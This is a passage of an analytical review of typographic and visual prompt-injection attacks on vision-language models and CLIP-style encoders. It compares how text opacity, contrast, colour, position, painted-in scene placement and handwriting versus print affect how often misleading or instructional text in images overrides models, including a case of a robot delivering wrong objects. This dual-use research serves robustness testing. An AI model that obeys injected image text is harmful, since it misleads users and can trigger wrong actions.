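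*Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether open models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Ovis and Qwen families could transcribe text that people could hardly see. Some of the text was at 25% opacity on photographs, and some was 5 levels away from a plain black or white background. Most of the models still transcribed it well, especially on the plain backgrounds.

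The overlaid text in that study was an instruction to give a particular reply, so the success rates don't measure the influence of a conflicting word. Several of the smaller models transcribed the instruction reliably but almost never followed it at any opacity, which shows that reading a text is not enough for it to change the answer. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model often followed the instruction, and did so nearly twice as often at full opacity as at 25%.

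If barely visible text can change a model's answers, then for some images it may be enough that the model can read the word, even when the word isn't prominent. Influence could then rise with opacity largely because the word becomes readable on more of the backgrounds. Prominence could still contribute, particularly at higher opacities, where most of the text should already be readable. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues measured transcription at each opacity, so their curves can't separate the effects of legibility and prominence.

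People also can't rule out the influence of text just because they see none in an image. It is less clear how often faint text survives ordinary handling. JPEG compression discards fine, low-contrast detail, so it might remove faint letters altogether. When Lee and colleagues compressed images with text overlays at three quality settings, the success rate rose. But those overlays were at 95% opacity, and compression also caused the detectors to make more errors on images without text.

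### Contrast on plain backgrounds

Plain backgrounds make it possible to vary contrast without the complication of the scene. Teker and colleagues showed CLIP colour words in conflicting ink and reduced the contrast between the letters and the background:

| Contrast | CLIP followed the word | CLIP followed the ink |
|---|---|---|
| High | 87.78% | 12.22% |
| Medium | 83.33% | 16.67% |
| Low | 67.78% | 32.22% |
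| None | 0% | 100% |

These shares correspond to CLIP following the word in 79, 75, 61 and 0 of the 90 conflicting images. The last condition is mainly a check, since letters identical to their background leave no visible word. From high to low contrast, the word lost only about a fifth of its influence.

Lowering the contrast may also have changed the background. At zero contrast CLIP picked the right ink colour every time, which would hardly have been possible on a white background, so the background presumably took on the colour of the letters. If the medium and low settings also tinted the background towards the ink colour, those images contained more of that colour as well as a fainter word, and both changes would make CLIP more likely to pick the ink colour.

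SigLIP-2 gave less regular results. The word won in 55.6% of cases at high contrast, 44.4% at medium and 22.2% at low, but 33.3% with no contrast at all. Many of the remaining cases were ties. The encoder can't read a word that isn't visible, so these figures must contain a good deal of noise. All the shares are multiples of one ninth, which suggests they may rest on very few separate cases.

Other changes in appearance had little effect on CLIP, which still identified the word far more often than the ink colour. Teker and colleagues also made 23,328 images in which the two conflicted, with varied background texture, tone, saturation and brightness. CLIP identified the word in 99.5% of these images and the ink colour in 15.9%, compared with 97.8% and 20.0% on the original white backgrounds.

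Readability seems to change abruptly with contrast. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, asked four open models to read single words at different levels of contrast. Accuracy rose from low to high over a narrow range, which depended on the model and the font size, with smaller text needing more contrast. A gradual decline like CLIP's could therefore be an average over words that become unreadable at different levels of contrast. Yellow and pink letters on a white background would probably become unreadable before blue and black ones.

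An arithmetic test is also relevant to the role of the background. In addition to their four photograph-based tasks, Cheng and colleagues made images of simple sums and added a wrong answer to each. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 38.0% without the added text, 40.2% with white text and 12.8% with black text. They don't describe the background, but given these results it was almost certainly white or close to it.

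In this test, opacity made hardly any difference. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 15.2% with text at 20% opacity and 12.4% with opaque text. InstructBLIP's accuracy was 29.0% without the wrong answer in the image, 8.4% with it at 20% opacity and 13.0% with it at full opacity, so faint text lowered accuracy slightly more. Black text at 20% opacity differs from a white background by 51 brightness levels, which was apparently enough for its full effect. The gradual effect of opacity in photographs therefore seems to come from their varied and uneven backgrounds. The comparison is imperfect, because a wrong number next to a sum conflicts with other text, whereas a wrong label on a photograph conflicts with an object.

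### The colour of the text

Cheng and colleagues also overlaid the wrong answers in 23 colours. The most damaging colours differed from task to task. The table gives accuracy for five of them, with LLaVA-1.5 first and InstructBLIP second:

| Text colour | Naming an object | Counting | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 97.8% / 97.8% | 74.7% / 84.2% | 38.0% / 29.0% |
| White | 38.6% / 64.4% | 38.7% / 54.2% | 40.2% / 28.1% |
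| Yellow | 37.8% / 69.2% | 26.3% / 53.2% | 19.6% / 12.5% |
| Dark yellow | 57.6% / 86.0% | 39.5% / 57.6% | 13.0% / 14.5% |
| Dark blue | 44.6% / 73.8% | 26.6% / 41.3% | 14.0% / 14.8% |
| Black | 42.0% / 72.0% | 24.2% / 37.1% | 12.8% / 14.4% |

White and yellow were among the strongest colours in object naming and in questions that needed everyday knowledge. In counting, black was the strongest for both models and white was one of the weakest for LLaVA-1.5, so a fixed preference for certain hues can't explain the difference between tasks.

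Contrast with the usual background could explain why the effect of text colour varied between kinds of image. Most photographs are largely mid-tones and shadows, so white letters stand out on them. Pictures of a countable set of objects, such as six plates, often have a plain white background, on which black letters stand out most. Cheng and colleagues did not report the backgrounds, so this part of the explanation is a guess. The arithmetic images support it, because their background was almost certainly white and white text had no effect.

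Text of the same hue can have different effects depending on how light it is. In object naming, light yellow text reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to 37.8% and dark yellow text to 57.6%. For InstructBLIP the figures were 65.6% and 86.0%, so both models lost about 20 points more with the lighter version. Dark yellow is a mid-tone, close in brightness to much of an ordinary photograph. Black and dark blue text also reduced accuracy more than dark yellow did, so the effect seems to depend on how far the text's brightness is from the middle of the range, in either direction.

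Brightness alone doesn't explain why yellow text lowered LLaVA-1.5's counting accuracy to 26.3%, almost as far as black did. Pure yellow has more than 90% of the luminance of white, so if only brightness mattered, yellow text should have almost no effect on a white background. But the encoder receives the red, green and blue values separately, and yellow differs from white only in blue, by the full 255 levels. LLaVA-1.5 may be able to read letters from that difference alone. The arithmetic test suggests that it can, since yellow text halved its accuracy there. InstructBLIP's counting results were more consistent with brightness, with yellow and white text having about equally weak effects.

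The exact ranking of the colours is not very reliable. The counting task had 380 pictures, so one percentage point is about four pictures, and many neighbouring colours in the ranking are only a point or two apart. Hue also had little visible effect in the colour-naming task, even though the colour of the letters could have suggested an answer. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy there was between 58% and 65% for all 23 text colours.

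The colour of the surrounding object can also matter when it has a meaning of its own. Teker and colleagues generated a few realistic images in which a word conflicts with the colour around it, and compared how well CLIP matched each image to a caption about the word and a caption about the colour. CLIP matched a green sign that read "STOP" better to the colour caption, but it matched a red sign that read "EXIT" much better to the word caption. They suggest that strongly coloured areas draw CLIP towards the colour and prominent lettering draws it towards the word. This is only an illustration, because there were about ten images and they differed in many respects.

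### Emphasis within a written passage

Lower contrast may have made the word harder to read in all the experiments on faint text, but Ide and colleagues changed the colour of words that stayed easy to read. They placed short sentences on a white page and asked four open models whether the sentiment was positive, neutral or negative. Each sentence contained both positive and negative words, for instance praise for a system and criticism of its design. All the words were black in the standard version, while in the others either the positive or the negative words were in one of six hues at one of three strengths. The strongest green had a value of 136 out of 255, and the weakest colours were almost black, so every word kept a strong contrast with the page.

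They scored a positive verdict as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1:

sentiment shift = average score with coloured words − average score with black words

The test had 100 sentences, so a shift of +0.42 could mean that 42 verdicts moved up by one step, or that 21 moved from negative to positive. The largest shifts in each direction were:

| Model | Largest positive shift | Largest negative shift |
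|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna) | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | +0.03 | −0.01 |

Qwen2-VL's verdicts shifted most towards positive when the positive words were green or blue, and most towards negative when the negative words were red. In Qwen2-VL and IDEFICS2, stronger colours tended to produce larger shifts. The table shows the extremes among 36 coloured versions, so a typical change of colour had a smaller effect. The verdicts of the two LLaVA models hardly changed, even at the extremes.

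Colour may have its effect by making some words stand out (salience), or the colours may have meanings of their own, with green suggesting something good and red something bad. To test the second explanation, Ide and colleagues measured where CLIP's vectors for coloured words lay on a scale from "good" to "bad". Words in green lay nearer the good end, and words in certain shades of blue lay nearest the bad end. But blue was one of the two colours that made Qwen2-VL's verdicts most positive when applied to positive words. This fits salience better than meaning, although Qwen2-VL uses a different vision encoder, which may treat blue differently.

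The effect also depended on how the text was arranged. In longer passages with all the praise in one half and all the criticism in the other, Qwen2-VL's answer always matched the second half, regardless of colour. IDEFICS2's answer usually matched the first half. Ide and colleagues conclude that word order mattered more than colour in such passages, but for IDEFICS2 the gap between the largest positive and negative shifts grew from 0.52 to 0.78.

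Their last experiment concerned contrast. They took 100 questions with short passages that contained the answers, and put each question and passage together in one image. One wrong word in the passage, the decoy, was black. It was the word whose meaning CLIP judged closest to that of the right answer. The rest of the text was grey, at one of six levels from 1, which is practically black, to 240, which is almost white. They then counted how many of each model's answers contained the decoy:

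| Grey level of the other text | 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 192 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS2-8B | 24% | 23% | 24% | 27% | 32% | 36% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 27% | 25% | 26% | 24% | 24% | 27% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna) | 19% | 19% | 20% | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 5% | 6% |

The first column is effectively a control, because the decoy doesn't stand out at level 1. IDEFICS2 included the decoy in 24% of its answers at that level, and making the rest of the text faint added 12 points. The same change added 6 points for the Vicuna version of LLaVA, 2 points for Qwen2-VL (two answers out of 100) and none for the Mistral version of LLaVA.

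The models that copied the decoy most often also did poorly at the task. Ide and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct ones. IDEFICS2 and both LLaVA models scored about 0.05 even without a highlighted word, while Qwen2-VL scored 0.745. A model that can barely use the passage may pick out whatever it can read, and at level 240 the decoy is nearly the only readable word. For Qwen2-VL, highlighting the right answer raised the score to 0.828, but highlighting the decoy lowered it only to 0.738. Part of the gain probably came from legibility, since the answer stayed black when the rest of the text was almost invisible.

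Both experiments test how words compete with each other. Their images contain no clock or truck for the writing to contradict, so they can't show whether a brighter "taxi" would more often override a picture of a clock. The sentiment results do show that, in at least some models, emphasizing a word can change its influence when its legibility stays about the same. Opacity experiments on photographs can't establish this, because they change emphasis and legibility together.

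A sharper outline may give a word a similar advantage over other text in the same image. Each image in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* superimposed two texts, one in thin, sharp lines and the other in soft shading. Six models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families transcribed the sharp text exactly in 80% to 99.7% of the images. They transcribed the shaded text in at most 1%, even when the prompt explained how to find it. People read the shaded text in 96.3% of the images.

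When the researchers shrank the images from 512 to 64 pixels square, the thin lines vanished and the models read the shaded text in 94% to 100% of cases. The sharp letters may have kept the models from reading the soft ones at full size, which would be an extreme case of salience. But shrinking also makes blurred edges steeper and fits each letter into fewer patches. The test did not include the shaded text alone at full size, so the models may be unable to read such large, soft letters even without the sharp ones.

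## Position in the image

Moving a word from the middle of a photograph to a corner usually changes more than its position. The word may end up further from the object that the question is about, or it may stop covering part of that object. It may look more natural on a wall or sign in the corner than floating over the middle of the scene. It may also become easier or harder to read because the background behind the letters is different. Each of these changes could alter the word's influence for a different reason, and most experiments changed several at once.

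### A four-by-four grid

The most detailed results on text position come from tests of two 2023 models. Cheng and colleagues divided each image into a four-by-four grid and tested the effect of writing the wrong answer in each cell. The table shows how often the models still named the object correctly, with LLaVA-1.5 first and InstructBLIP second. Both scored 97.8% without added text.

| | Column 1 (left) | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 (right) |
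|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (top) | 62.2% / 68.2% | 49.2% / 64.6% | 44.8% / 62.8% | 63.2% / 65.6% |
| Row 2 | 56.8% / 67.0% | 47.2% / 66.0% | 41.6% / 65.8% | 60.2% / 67.6% |
| Row 3 | 54.0% / 68.2% | 43.0% / 64.2% | 39.2% / 64.2% | 58.0% / 67.4% |
| Row 4 (bottom) | 59.0% / 68.8% | 46.6% / 65.0% | 44.8% / 65.4% | 63.4% / 70.6% |

Position affected LLaVA-1.5 much more than InstructBLIP. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy ranged from 39.2% to 63.4% depending on where the word appeared, while InstructBLIP's stayed between 62.8% and 70.6%. For LLaVA-1.5, the word's column mattered much more than its row. Accuracy averaged about 60% with the word in an outer column and 45% in an inner one, while the averages for the four rows differed by only 6 points.

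The word's column mattered more when the models had to name a colour. LLaVA-1.5 scored 89.5% without text, 80% to 85% with the word in an outer column, and 57% to 75% with it in an inner one. InstructBLIP scored between 46% and 58% and did no better when the word was in an outer column. The column made little difference to either model in counting.

Cheng and colleagues placed text in the second row and second column when they later tested newer models. This was not the most influential position, because text in the third row and third column had lowered both earlier models' accuracy further in all four photograph-based tasks.

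### Why the outer columns mattered less to LLaVA-1.5

Some words near the right edge may have run off the picture. In a photograph 500 pixels wide, each column is 125 pixels wide and fits about 16 characters at the largest font size, and some category names are longer. But clipping can't explain the results for colour, where the wrong answers were short words such as "green". Clipping would also have affected InstructBLIP, which received the same files.

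More likely, LLaVA-1.5's software cropped the photographs. The model's original code adds plain borders to make a photograph square, but some versions use CLIP's standard procedure, which scales the shorter side to fit and cuts off both ends of the longer side. In a 4:3 landscape photograph, this removes an eighth of the width at each end, or half of each outer column. A word centred in one of those columns would lose about half its letters. InstructBLIP normally squeezes the whole picture into a square, so it would still receive the complete word.

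Cheng and colleagues do not describe this step, so cropping remains a guess, but it fits the results well. Cropping would affect columns more than rows because most photographs are wider than they are tall. It would also have little effect in the counting task if many of the pictures used there were close to square.

The arithmetic test offers further support. With the wrong answer in white, which was probably invisible against the background, LLaVA-1.5 solved 40.2% of the sums and InstructBLIP 28.1%. In the position test, LLaVA-1.5 did about as well as with white text when the wrong answer was in the top left corner (41.0%) or the bottom corners (36.2% and 37.8%), but its accuracy fell to 9.8% when the wrong answer was in the second row and second column. InstructBLIP solved only 7% to 12% of the sums with the wrong answer in any corner, so the corner numbers were evidently present and readable.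 LLaVA-1.5 seems not to have received most of them.

A weakness of the vision encoder near the edges is a less likely cause. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to read three-digit numbers placed all over an image, most models had trouble on the right side, but LLaVA-1.5 did not. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) found that image encoders in retrieval systems favour the beginning and end of an image. If that means the top and bottom, where encoders usually start and finish numbering the patches, the outer rows of Cheng and colleagues' grid should have had the most influence, but LLaVA-1.5 showed the opposite pattern in object naming.

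Central text might also have hidden the object, but a ten-letter word at the largest font size covers only about 0.6% of a 500 × 375 pixel photograph. The word also hid the same part of the picture from both models, yet InstructBLIP was only 3 points less accurate with the word in an inner column than in an outer one, while LLaVA-1.5 was 15 points less accurate. If covering affects the two models about equally, it can account for only a small part of LLaVA-1.5's difference.

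Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so central text is usually close to the object the question is about. This could also have contributed to InstructBLIP's 3 points. The colour questions are a better hint that the content of the picture matters. Both models made more mistakes on them as the word moved down the image, with average accuracy falling from 79% in the top row to 71% in the bottom row for LLaVA-1.5, and from 55% to 48% for InstructBLIP. Many of these questions were about indoor photographs, where furniture and small objects are often in the lower half. A word there was probably closer to the object whose colour the model had to name, although the word may also have been easier to read against that part of the background.

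### Place in the frame in newer models

When the question is whether a photograph is real or AI-generated, no single object is in question, so distance from the object hardly matters. Lee and colleagues tested their misleading overlays at six places along the top and bottom edges:

| | Top left | Top centre | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom centre | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 31.88% | 32.50% | 32.50% | 36.88% | 41.25% | 37.88% |
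| The other detector | 38.88% | 36.13% | 39.50% | 36.13% | 34.63% | 33.38% |
| Both together | 35.38% | 34.31% | 36.00% | 36.50% | 37.94% | 35.63% |

The combined attack success rate varied little with position, from 34.31% to 37.94%, but this partly hides a difference between the two detectors. Text at the bottom misled one of them more often than text at the top did, and the reverse was true of the other. Both patterns held on the left, in the centre and on the right, which makes them less likely to be chance, although the test used only 200 images. Lee and colleagues did not test text in the middle of the image, so these results can't show whether central text has more influence than text at the edge.

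Newer general-purpose models also differ in which part of the frame matters most. In their study of written instructions, Cheng and colleagues added a line telling the model to answer only "sorry" to questions about an object's category, colour, number or size. They tested four positions, labelled A1 to A4. An earlier study by the same group used these labels for four horizontal bands from top to bottom, so they probably mean the same here. Seven of the twelve open models almost never obeyed the line at any position. The other five obeyed it at these rates:

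| Model | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-72B | 35.0% | 58.3% | 60.7% | 68.8% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 6.5% | 13.8% | 12.5% | 26.6% |
| Ovis2-16B | 33.6% | 42.3% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| Ovis2-34B | 31.4% | 38.4% | 36.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 82.3% | 90.7% | 86.5% | 90.3% |

The position that worked best on LLaVA-1.6-72B worked worst on Ovis2-34B, so a rule such as "text at the bottom counts most" would not hold across models. Position made little difference for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, perhaps because the model followed the instruction so often that a better position could add little. Position may also have a different effect on how often a model follows an instruction than on how often it treats a label as true.

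In *Not Just Text*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) added words to portraits and gave the portraits to image generators that produce a new picture from an existing one. The word affected the new picture about equally whichever of the portrait's four bands it was in.

### Distance from the object and covering

To test many positions within a single picture, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *SceneTAP*, moved a wrong answer across an image in steps of 10 pixels. At each position they compared the scores that LLaVA-1.5 gave to the two possible answers before choosing one:

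strength = score of the wrong answer − score of the right answer

This measure can detect a change in the model's preference even if its final answer stays the same. In one picture, the question was about the colour of a white towel, and the added word "gray" had the most effect when placed around the towel. In the other, the model had to identify a garter snake, and the word "plate" had the most effect when placed around the snake's body.

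These maps suggest that distance from the object matters, but they cover only two pictures. In the snake picture, the word may have hidden part of the animal when its effect was strongest. The towel picture is better evidence, because a few letters leave most of the towel's colour visible. Cao and colleagues did not repeat the test with an unrelated word, which would have shown how much of the effect came from covering the object.

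Cao and colleagues compared text in the centre of the picture with text on a white margin beside it, where the text covers nothing. InstructBLIP answered 32.6% of the object-naming questions wrongly with margin text and 29.6% with central text. For counting questions, the figures were 62.6% and 44.7%. Text can therefore strongly influence InstructBLIP without hiding any of the picture.

In colour naming, margin text raised LLaVA-1.5's error rate only from 10.8% to 11.3%, while it raised InstructBLIP's from 8.7% to 27.7%. In counting, margin text affected LLaVA-1.5 more than central text did. The same differences between models and tasks appeared in the four-by-four grid, which is consistent with cropping being the cause in both studies.

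Distance can also matter because of software outside the model. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) simulated a household robot that crops a rectangle around each object it detects and classifies the contents with CLIP. They put stickers on tables, chairs and floors, each bearing the name of the object the robot was looking for. A sticker could affect CLIP's classification only if it fell inside one of the rectangles, but it did not have to touch the object. The stickers caused errors in 67.8% of 59 trials, and in some of these the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. Iranmanesh and Liu chose these trials from 1,199 because they could clearly attribute any failure to the stickers, so the rate doesn't apply to the robot's work in general.

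### Text on surfaces in the scene

Cao and colleagues mainly aimed to make added text look as if it belonged in the scene. Given each picture, its question and the right answer, GPT-4o proposed a misleading text and a surface for it, such as a wall, a sign or a T-shirt. An image generator then painted the text onto that surface. In one example, the word "veggies" appears on the wall above an ice cream freezer.

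They compared this method with plain text in the centre and on a white margin. Their success rate isn't zero for images without added text, so it evidently includes ordinary mistakes. The table gives it as a percentage of wrong answers:

| Task | Model | No text | Centre | Margin | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | LLaVA-1.5 | 1.2% | 43.8% | 18.0% | 39.4% |
| | GPT-4o | 0.2% | 6.4% | 1.8% | 7.8% |
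| Naming a colour | LLaVA-1.5 | 10.8% | 19.5% | 11.3% | 28.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 3.1% | 10.8% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Counting | LLaVA-1.5 | 16.3% | 46.1% | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| | GPT-4o | 2.4% | 6.8% | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Everyday knowledge | LLaVA-1.5 | 9.7% | 42.9% | 31.0% | 44.3% |
| | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 26.0% | 17.7% | 39.0% |
| Open questions | LLaVA-1.5 | 27.4% | 32.6% | 29.4% | 55.4% |
| | GPT-4o | 35.6% | 39.8% | 37.2% | 52.4% |

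Text on a surface caused more errors than central text for every model and task except LLaVA-1.5 on object naming. Averaged across all four models and the four tasks with two answer options, the error rate was 12.4% without text, 29.1% with central text and 44.3% with text on a surface. That average includes MiniGPT-v2's results for colour and counting, which look unreliable because they are identical in every condition, which suggests a copying error.

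Some of the gain came from the choice of words. Cao and colleagues introduced the parts of their method one at a time to separate wording from placement, and tested each version on LLaVA-1.5. For questions with two options, the added text was always the wrong option, and having GPT-4o plan the text made little difference. For open questions, GPT-4o could choose any wrong answer, and its choice raised the error rate considerably even when the text stayed in the centre.

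Moving the text from the centre to the planned location raised the error rate for both colour naming and open questions. A second round of planning made the locations more natural but slightly less effective. Painting the text into the scene then raised the error rate again. The wording was practically fixed in colour naming, so placement and painting must account for nearly all of the 8.7-point increase over central text. For open questions the total increase was 22.8 points, and wording contributed a good part of it.

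This doesn't show that text gains influence by looking natural. GPT-4o was instructed to put the text on the object the question was about, or close to it if the text would change the property being asked about. The planned locations therefore differed from the centre in how far the text was from the object and how much of it the text covered, as well as in the surface the text was on. The painting step is closer to a test of naturalness, but the generator fits the lettering to the chosen area, so the size and contrast of the letters probably changed too. The generator may also have altered the object.

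The painted text did not always look natural either. GPT-4o rated it on ten criteria, including lighting, perspective and whether text would normally appear on that surface. Its average scores ranged from 4.7 to 6.1 out of 10 across the image sets, compared with 0.8 to 3.3 for central text.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Mirroring a photograph could separate place in the frame from distance to the object. The experimenter would choose square photographs with the object on one side, so that no software needs to crop them, and put the same word on the left or the right without touching the object. Flipping the photograph but not the word gives four versions:

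| | Word on the left | Word on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Object on the left | near | far |
| Object on the right | far | near |

If place in the frame matters, the word should have more influence on one side, wherever the object is. If distance from the object matters, the word should have more influence in the two "near" versions. Asking the model to transcribe the word in each version would show whether there are positions where it can't read the text.

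To measure how much covering the object matters, the experimenter would also put the word on the object and compare its effect with that of an unrelated word of the same length in the same place. *Timage* (2026) already provides a method for producing the "near" versions in large numbers. To help the model, it writes the user's question into the picture, near the relevant object but never on top of it.

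To test whether placing text on a surface in the scene changes its effect, an experiment would need to show the same word at the same spot, size and contrast, once as a flat overlay and once as part of the scene. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) includes photographs that could serve as a starting point, with realistic conflicting text added by an image editor in seven visual styles. The comparison would also need versions of these photographs with matching flat overlays.

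## Handwriting, print and typeface

*SCAM*, the collection of photographs of objects beside misleading sticky notes, pairs text in a scene with an overlay in the same place, but the scene text is handwritten and the overlay is printed. Each of the 1,162 original photographs has a control version with the word painted over. Westerhoff and colleagues also made a third version, in which they digitally put the same word back in the font Roboto and the colour of the original ink.

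Nine people took the photographs, each with a different smartphone, so the handwriting, lighting and sharpness vary. The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. Earlier collections of photographed text had fewer words and no printed counterparts. Materzyńska and colleagues (2022) used 8 words in 180 images, PAINT (2022) had 87 words in 110 images, and RTA-100 (2023) had 100 words in 1,000 images.

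### Encoders and print

The 99 encoders that Westerhoff and colleagues tested were on average about 26 percentage points less accurate with the handwritten word than with the blank note, and about 36 points less accurate with the printed word. Among encoders that correctly labelled more than 90% of the blank-note photographs, the average encoder chose the wrong label for 359 handwritten images, and it was also wrong on 341 of these when the word was printed. It was wrong on another 154 images only when the word was printed.

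This is what we would expect if print were simply easier to read. An encoder that can read someone's handwriting can almost always read Roboto too, but many encoders that can read Roboto may fail on handwriting. The difference should then shrink in encoders that receive the letters in finer detail. Among OpenAI's patch-based CLIP encoders, it does:

| Encoder | Patches per image | Accuracy with handwriting | Accuracy with print | Difference |
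|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 49 | 60.81% | 33.59% | 27.2 points |
| ViT-B-16 | 196 | 39.71% | 20.24% | 19.5 points |
| ViT-L-14 | 256 | 40.14% | 26.61% | 13.5 points |
| ViT-L-14-336 | 576 | 33.85% | 26.44% | 7.4 points |

OpenAI also trained CLIP encoders of an older design that does not cut the image into patches. One of these, with a 224-pixel input, was 14.2 points less accurate with print than with handwriting. The difference was 0.3 points for the largest, which has a 448-pixel input.

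Most of these encoders differ in both network size and resolution. The last two rows of the table give the cleanest comparison because they show the same network design at two resolutions. In other encoders, raising the resolution alone usually narrowed the gap, but it made no difference in one case and widened the gap slightly in another. Legibility therefore probably explains much, but perhaps not all, of print's greater influence on encoders.

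### Chat models

Some chat models are more vulnerable to handwriting and others to print. Westerhoff and colleagues tested twelve models. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026), a study of how to protect models from misleading text, tested four more on the handwritten and printed versions. The table combines both sets of results. A positive difference means that handwriting misled the model more often.

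| Model | Accuracy with handwriting | Accuracy with print | Print minus handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.02% | 64.80% | +12.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.05% | 64.80% | +6.8 |
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 39.50% | 44.04% | +4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 71.01% | 74.65% | +3.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 58.43% | 61.45% | +3.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.68% | 87.09% | +2.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.67% | 83.65% | +2.0 |
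| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 84.85% | 85.11% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1% | 99.0% | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.13% | 90.28% | −0.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.12% | 87.18% | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 96.82% | 94.58% | −2.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 58.00% | 55.42% | −2.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 86.8% | −6.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 67.6% | −11.1 |

Handwriting misled eight of the models more often than print did, and the other eight less often. Five of the differences are below one percentage point, or fewer than a dozen images. The two largest are clearly not due to chance. Gemma 3 12B was wrong on about 149 more images with handwriting, and InternVL3.5-8B was wrong on about 129 more with print.

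Legibility could explain InternVL's result but probably not Gemma's, because Gemma is unlikely to read handwriting better than Roboto. The results for the four LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested are also hard to explain by legibility. All four use the encoder ViT-L-14-336. When the researchers tested that encoder alone, print misled it more often than handwriting did, but handwriting misled three of the four chat models more often. The language model may treat the two kinds of writing differently, or the chat models may receive the image in a different form, such as several enlarged pieces. These reversals are small, at 0.3 to 4.5 points.

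### Printed overlays as a substitute for handwriting

Adding words with software is much cheaper than writing notes and photographing them, so most researchers do the former. In the 2026 journal version of their study, Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital text is a reliable proxy for handwritten text when testing how well models resist misleading words. Part of their evidence is a count of how often the two versions misled the same model on the same photograph. For the average of their twelve chat models, the counts were:

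| | Print misled the model | Print did not mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting misled the model | 201 | 124 |
| Handwriting did not mislead it | 96 | 741 |

Handwriting misled the average model on 325 images (28.0%) and print on 297 (25.6%). These totals include ordinary mistakes, but only a few, since the models were wrong on only about 16 images when the note was blank.

Handwriting and print misled the models on similar numbers of images, but partly on different ones. Print misled the average model on 201 of the 325 images where handwriting did, or 62%. For the average encoder, the figure was 95%. The models' overlap is still well above the roughly 114 images expected from the twelve models' accuracies if the two versions had misled each model independently.

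Some of the mismatch may be noise. Westerhoff and colleagues randomly assigned the object to option (a) or (b), so a model biased towards one letter could change its answer if the order differed between the two versions. Many chat models also give different answers to the same input. Testing the handwritten photographs twice would have shown how much the answers vary when the lettering stays the same.

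Digital text is a good substitute for handwriting when ranking chat models, because GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Scout came first, second and third with both, and LLaVA-Llama3 came last with both. It is less suitable for estimating how much handwriting affects an encoder, since it overstates the average drop by 10 points. It also poorly predicts whether a particular handwritten note will mislead a particular chat model.

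### Differences other than the shapes of the letters

The handwritten and printed versions of a photograph differ in more than their letterforms. The handwriting is real ink on paper, photographed along with any shadows, blur and curl in the note. The printed letters have sharp edges and uniform colour, and they are on a flat patch of paint because covering the handwriting also removed the texture of the paper.

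These differences could increase or decrease the influence of print. Sharp letters on an even background are easier to read, which would increase it. But a flat patch with perfect lettering may look edited, and a model that detects this might give the word less weight. Letter size could also matter. Westerhoff and colleagues matched the ink colour but do not describe matching letter height or stroke thickness.

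Two more versions of each photograph would separate the effect of the letterforms from the effect of how the text got into the image. In one, the photographer would stick a printed label on the note. In the other, software would add a scan of the handwriting to the painted note. If handwriting itself matters, its effect should differ from that of print both when the text is photographed and when software adds it. If it only matters whether the text was physically in the scene, the photographed label should have the same effect as the photographed handwriting.

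### Typeface and legibility

Software-rendered text on a plain background avoids the problems of ink and lighting. Several studies have used this kind of text to compare fonts, but they test how well models answer questions written in the image, not whether a word overrides what the picture shows.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, tested seven models on questions about mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They presented the questions as images in a standard font, in inverted colours, in a monospaced font and in a font that imitates handwriting. The choice of font changed accuracy by up to 47 points. The handwriting font lowered accuracy the most, while inverted colours and the monospaced font had little effect.

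*VISTA-Bench* found a smaller loss. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 68.5% of general-knowledge questions correctly when the text was in Arial and 64.5% when it was in Brush Script, which imitates brush lettering. Times New Roman and Cambria gave about the same results as Arial.

By contrast, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, found that font had no clear effect on performance, even though one of the three fonts they tested was cursive. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because van Sprang and colleagues measured whether a model answers a question the same way in text and in an image, rather than whether it answers correctly. Van Sprang and colleagues' choice of questions seems at least as important. They analysed only the questions that each model had first transcribed perfectly from the image, which removes any effect a font has by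 making text harder to read.

The two results are compatible, since a font that imitates handwriting can lower accuracy considerably when it makes some of the text unreadable, but have little effect when the model has read everything. That would mean typeface matters mainly because it affects legibility. Colour and resolution did affect performance even on perfectly transcribed questions, so the method could detect effects not caused by misreading.

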